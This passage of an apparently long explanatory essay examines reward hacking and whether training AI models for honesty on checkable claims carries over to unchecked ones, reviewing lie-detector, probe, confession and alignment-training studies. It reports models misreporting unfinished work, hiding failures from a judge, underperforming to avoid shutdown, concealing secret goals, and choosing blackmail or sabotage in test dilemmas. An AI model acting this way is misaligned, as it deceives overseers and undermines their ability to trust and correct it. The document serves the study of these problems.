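| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

Both teachers would have the same test scores. If the school values an hour on tested skills at 1 and an hour on untested skills at 3, the largest bonus reduces the total value from 16 to 12 when the tasks compete and raises it from 16 to 36 when they help each other.

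Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus, counting the worker's costs as well as the employer's gains. With perfect measurement, it is 1 − 3*g* in this example. The best bonus is therefore 2.5 when the tasks help each other and −0.5 when they compete, so in the second case the school would gain by slightly discouraging test preparation. Noisy measurement moves the best bonus closer to zero because it makes the worker's pay depend on luck.

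### How far the analogy with training goes

Experiments on language models show both patterns. Under the all-or-nothing support reward, accuracy traded off against coverage, because a model can easily avoid an unsupported sentence by leaving the point out. Citing evidence and solving the puzzle helped each other under CaRR, because finding the evidence was part of finding the answer.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economic model to AI training in general. They assume that a model divides limited effort among several qualities of its output, only some of which the evaluation measures. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 describes how far the model's behavior is driven by the evaluation rather than by aims it already shares with the developer. If the developer gives a quality the weight *w* and the evaluation gives it the weight *r*, the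 model acts as if the weight were *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*. For an unmeasured quality, *r* is 0, so the weight is (1 − *λ*)*w*.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation measures only one of them, and both *w* and *r* are 1. With *λ* = 0.5, the model gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If the benefit of effort grows with its square root, the model does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, with 80% going to the measured quality and 20% to the other. An even split would be ideal. With *λ* = 0.2, the split is about 61% to 39%.

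Wang and Huang conclude that unmeasured qualities will get too little effort under any training method. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that effort on one quality does not improve another. They accept that the neglect is smaller when the qualities are related, but argue that some remains unless the measured qualities fully account for the unmeasured ones. "Too little" means less than the ideal share of a fixed amount of effort. It doesn't mean that training makes the unmeasured qualities worse than they were, which is often what a developer wants to know. The result does not apply if the evaluation covers every quality, which they consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI.

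The comparison with a worker is weakest in how the reward takes effect. A contractor can see what a contract leaves out by reading it, but a model discovers gaps only through training. That is why exploration mattered so much in Cundy and Gleave's experiment and has no counterpart in the contractor example. A bonus also changes how a worker spends time while it lasts, whereas training changes the weights the model uses for every task, which is how the habit of cheating on exploitable coding tasks spread to other tasks.

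The KL penalty has a closer parallel in the fixed wage, which works only for a worker who will do some of the unmeasured task anyway. Similarly, the penalty works only for a model that already behaves well where nobody checks. In both cases, the employer or developer gives up some improvement on the measured task to protect performance on the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to divide the work. They show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. A developer could similarly train one model to find and verify references, with a strong reward for accuracy, and have a separate model write the argument. The strong reward would then not affect the writing model's training. But the division would achieve little if the developer also rewarded the writing model for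 the number of verified references, because that model would again earn more reward by adding references at the expense of the argument.

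## Whether honesty on checkable claims carries over to the rest

An honesty probe works only if a model that is truthful where someone can check it is also truthful where nobody can. Developers who reward a model for passing checks rely on a stronger assumption, that making it more truthful on checkable claims also makes it more truthful on the rest. The first assumption can hold while the second fails. For example, models that invent few references may also tend to draw careful conclusions, but training a model to cite only real references may leave its conclusions unchanged.

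One argument for carry-over is that honesty may be a single disposition. The same weights produce every sentence of an answer, so training on one kind of claim can change how a model handles others. Bad behavior has spread this way in a model that Qi and colleagues trained on exploitable coding tasks, which later attacked other organizations' systems in simulations. Another argument is that a model has to treat all its claims alike if it can't predict which ones someone will check. References in the same list look much alike, so randomly checking some of them encourages accuracy in all of them.

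Training may instead produce separate habits. A model can avoid every penalty for fake references by leaving out the ones it can't recall, but that rule has no bearing on how it describes a study's findings. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 found a similar split: the model made fewer false claims of finished work but was less honest under pressure. A model can also often tell what a program is able to check, because a DOI looks very different from a judgment about the state of a field. Separate habits can form without the model planning it, since training puts no direct pressure on the judgment if only the DOIs affect the reward. The argument from uncertainty is therefore strongest for claims that resemble the checked ones and weakest for judgments, where an overseer most needs it.

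### Whether falsehoods look alike inside a model

If a model represented all its falsehoods in the same way, a detector trained on checkable lies should also catch lies that nobody can check. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a project for Anthropic's fellowship program, tested how well such detectors generalize. The researchers put openly available models in 12 situations that encourage lying. In one, a chess-playing model chose a worse move after its instructions warned that exceeding a set rating would mean permanent shutdown. To separate lies from mistakes, the researchers checked whether a model's answer under pressure contradicted its answer under neutral conditions. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases and changed about a quarter of the labels, so the line between lying and confusion was often unclear.

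The researchers fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 to answer the question "Did you lie?" about these conversations. They trained on half the types of lie and kept the other half for testing. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance). On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more types of lie in the training data did not help.

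The detectors worked mainly across similar situations. One trained on false denials of an ability also worked on the chess lies, which also involve pretending to lack an ability, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play. This may be partly because some of the responses labeled as lies are not lies. A model that plays a company spokesperson and denies a product defect may only be acting, and a model that gives a false reason for its answer may not have access to the real one. If so, the labeled responses may have no common feature for a detector to find.

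How often the models lied also depended heavily on the situation. Every model lied in more than 76% of cases that tempted it to hide its abilities, but in less than about 32% of cases that tempted it to agree with a mistaken user. An overseer who tested only the second kind of case would badly underestimate how often the models lie in the first. Testing one kind could still help rank models if those that lie least in one situation also tend to lie least in others.

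Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained activation probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes barely beat chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

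A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including sycophantic lies, worked on all of them. A common signal therefore exists, but training on one kind of falsehood may not find it, and developers can train only on kinds of lies that someone has thought of. The common signal also doesn't seem to control the model's answers. Shifting a smaller model's activations along directions specific to one kind of statement made it favor correct answers to factual questions slightly more on average, while shifting them along the common direction made it favor correct answers slightly less. Factual questions suit the specific directions better, so this test doesn't rule out that the common signal controls answers, but it gives no evidence that it does.

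The gap between factual and sycophantic falsehoods is a problem for honesty probes built from references. The fragments that a program can check are mostly factual, but a model's judgments give it the most room to tell users what they want to hear. Chat training seems to widen this gap. Probes trained on factual and similar statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in two Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions.

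Detectors trained on one set of claims can work on others when the lies are plain statements of fact. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected these falsehoods about as well as the censored model did when asked to classify its own answers. The censored model, in turn, did nearly as well as an uncensored one. But detectors can fail even on factual claims, and Naboulsi's general truth probe could not detect invented references.

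How the model came to lie also matters. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of lie detectors, *"Did you lie?"* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning had median accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt requested, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies learned in training, where 0.5 is chance. One of the three worked when a prompt produced a particular hidden behavior but failed when training produced it. Success on prompted lies is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch lies the model learned in training.

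### Training models to admit mistakes

A more direct approach is to train a model to be honest about one thing and measure its honesty about another. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a wrong one. In both versions, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. An answer key is enough to check every claim in these 770 examples.

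The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal. In one, it arranged conference travel and was told to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more, and to keep this confidential. Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. After the training, it nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. The training only made its answers to questions more honest, and it still pursued the secret goals about as successfully as before.

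This is the strongest evidence for carry-over, but part of the effect may come from disobedience. To admit the goal, the model had to break an instruction to keep it secret, and the training had made it less obedient in general. When system instructions conflicted with a user's request, it followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. Also, the secret goals came from the prompt, and a goal acquired in training might be harder to get the model to admit.

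One of their variations bears directly on mechanical checks. The researchers chose hard questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, so it apparently believed that answer. Training it to call the answer false, as the answer key required, removed most of its honesty about secret goals, but much of that honesty returned when they trained it to call the answer true, as it believed. A program that checks answers against a reference can't detect what the model believes. If the model is sincerely mistaken, rewarding it for agreeing with the program may improve its knowledge, but it doesn't teach the model to report its own beliefs and may teach it to contradict them.

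The method also has a serious cost, because half of its examples show the model giving a wrong answer. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested a version trained on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would never have given by itself. It then answered 48% of a set of factual questions wrongly, although the original model had answered them all correctly when the researchers selected them. (The follow-up gives the original model's error rate on these questions as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another.)

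Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this damage by training GPT-4.1 on mistakes it actually makes. The error rate on the factual questions was then only 11%, but most of the carry-over disappeared. In one test, the model had instructions to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it. The version trained on errors it would never have made admitted a mistake 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as without the training.

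A program that checks references or code catches the model's real mistakes, so training on its verdicts resembles the version that carried over poorly. The comparison is loose, since the models in that study learned to admit mistakes, while training on reference checks rewards avoiding them. The cause of the difference between versions is also unknown. Chaurasia and colleagues suspected that models believe their own mistakes, but the results were similar whether the model gave the wrong answer about 13% or 65% of the time. All their results come from GPT-4.1, mostly with one training run per version.

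The censored Chinese models provide a more natural test, because their developers, not the researchers, had trained them to give false answers. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples unrelated to politics, in which the model answers honestly despite an instruction to deceive or admits an earlier deception. The models then gave more truthful answers about censored subjects, although no method in the study removed all the falsehoods. The fine-tuning examples show the model telling the truth when it had some reason not to. A reference check may supply few such examples, because a misremembered title is an error rather than a deception.

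### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for honesty in a report separate from its answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a request as usual and then writes a "confession," which lists what the request required and whether the answer complied. Another model judges the confession only on its honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. The researchers argue that telling the truth will usually be the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession, because a model that has cheated can point to the evidence, and the judge can confirm one admitted fault more easily than it can search for all possible faults.

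In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge caught fewer of its failures as training went on. The model's confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

The model learned to report its failures honestly while it was learning to disguise them in its answers. The same weights produced the reports and the answers, but each depended on its own reward. This helps oversight, because a developer who wants honest reports can reward them separately. It also counts against the idea that honesty is a single disposition, so the developer should not expect honesty in the reports to spread to the answers.

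The effect of training extended to tests unlike the training tasks. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to admit that it had failed a requirement and less likely to say that it was unsure. This could mean that its reports became more thorough rather than more honest, because a model that says it is unsure may not be hiding anything. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions appeared to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to avoid a consequence.

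False confessions are another problem. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives combined results for five tests of hallucination. The model made something up and admitted it 39.2% of the time, and made something up without admitting it 2.9% of the time. It confessed without having made anything up 11% of the time, and neither made anything up nor confessed 42.2% of the time. It therefore admitted about 93% of its inventions, but confessed falsely in about 21% of the cases where it had invented nothing. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly only to what people think to ask about. An overseer could ask whether a literature review leaves out contrary studies, but only if that fault had occurred to them.

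### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared training on cases that resemble a test with training on quite different material. It covered harmful conduct in general, not only honesty. The test placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

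| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful choices on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test result but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. An honesty probe has the same weakness if the developer also trains on it.

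The advice examples worked better. In these, the user faces the dilemma, and the model explains how to handle it in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Training on them matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on the audits. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the model made harmful choices 19% of the time.

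So training on a narrow set of cases can carry over, but here it did so when the examples explained the reasons for good behavior. A reference check gives a model a score without reasons. A developer could add examples that explain why an unsupported claim misleads readers. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles along with examples seemed to work best, though they did not test this with mechanical checks.

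### Overselling on work that is hard to check

People who give models large, open-ended tasks sometimes find them less honest about work that is hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He reported that the models often claimed to have finished when they had not, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making it clear. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program.

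In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed, so an automated check that ran them would have found nothing wrong. In its report, the model described the old versions as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done what he wanted, the model said it had not.

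This is one researcher's experience, not a measured rate. Greenblatt says he uses models in an unusual way, often leaving them to work unsupervised for long periods on very hard tasks, and he expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming. Some people told him OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He has also not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie.

Limited ability could explain much of what Greenblatt saw. Tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do, and a model that can't tell good work from bad may praise bad work sincerely. An agent that sees a test fail also knows there is a failure to report, but one that writes a weak argument gets no such signal. A model could therefore be equally honest on both kinds of work and still give accurate reports only on the checkable kind. Greenblatt accepts that for many of his examples he can't tell how much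 is limited ability and how much is misalignment.

The models usually admitted a problem as soon as he asked, which is his best evidence that ability is not the whole explanation. A direct question may have prompted the model to check its work for the first time, so an admission doesn't always show that it had detected the problem earlier. In one case, though, the model had error messages from a script for setting up computers but reported only that the job was done.

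If limited ability is the main cause, honesty probes are less useful, because an honest model that can't detect its own weak arguments would pass them and still mislead readers.

Anthropic's published assessments were more favorable than Greenblatt's. He quotes its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company called the model its best-aligned so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure." Both accounts could be right, because conduct that is hard to check is also hard to measure. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can help.

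Newer models have replaced the ones Greenblatt used, and later tests by OpenAI and Anthropic found fewer false reports. But those tests mostly covered coding and tool use, where researchers can check what the model did, so they provide little evidence about the tasks on which he expected the problem to last.

### A direct test of carry-over

A direct test would reward a model for honesty on one class of checkable claims and measure its honesty on another class that never affects the reward. For example:

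1. Researchers train one copy of a model with a reward that includes a check on whether its references exist. They train a second copy on the same questions with the same reward, minus that check.
2. Both copies then write reports on new questions. The researchers secretly check other claims in these reports, such as whether the model ran the analysis it describes and whether a cited study found what the report says.
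3. The researchers also ask about the same facts under neutral conditions, to separate lies from honest mistakes, and count the claims in each report in case one copy has simply learned to say less.

Suppose the reference check cuts fabricated references by three-quarters, from 40% to 10%, and false claims in the secretly checked class fall by one-fifth, from 30% to 24%. Some honesty has then carried over, but much less than you would expect from the training score. Detecting the smaller drop with 80% probability takes about 860 secretly checked claims from each copy, or more if errors cluster within reports. The researchers would also need several training runs of each kind.

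A third copy, trained with instructions that state exactly which claims the program checks, could help explain any carry-over. If honesty spread to unchecked claims in the first copy but not in this one, the cause was probably the model's uncertainty about which claims were checked. If it spread equally in both copies, a single disposition behind both kinds of claim would be the better explanation.

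None of the studies of lie detection, confession or alignment training discussed here ran this experiment. Li and colleagues came closest by training on checkable facts and testing something else. But they supplied the wrong answers themselves, and tested whether the model would admit a secret when asked, not whether its ordinary claims were true. Kutasov and colleagues used separate audits to measure carry-over but did not train on factual claims.

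The secretly checked claims must be checkable, or nobody could score them. Researchers could partly get around this by using progressively harder claims, from quotations to descriptions of a study's findings to judgments that take a panel of experts days to settle. If the improvement faded as the claims got harder to check, researchers would learn roughly how far a reference check can be trusted. They would still have to extrapolate to claims that even the experts can't settle.
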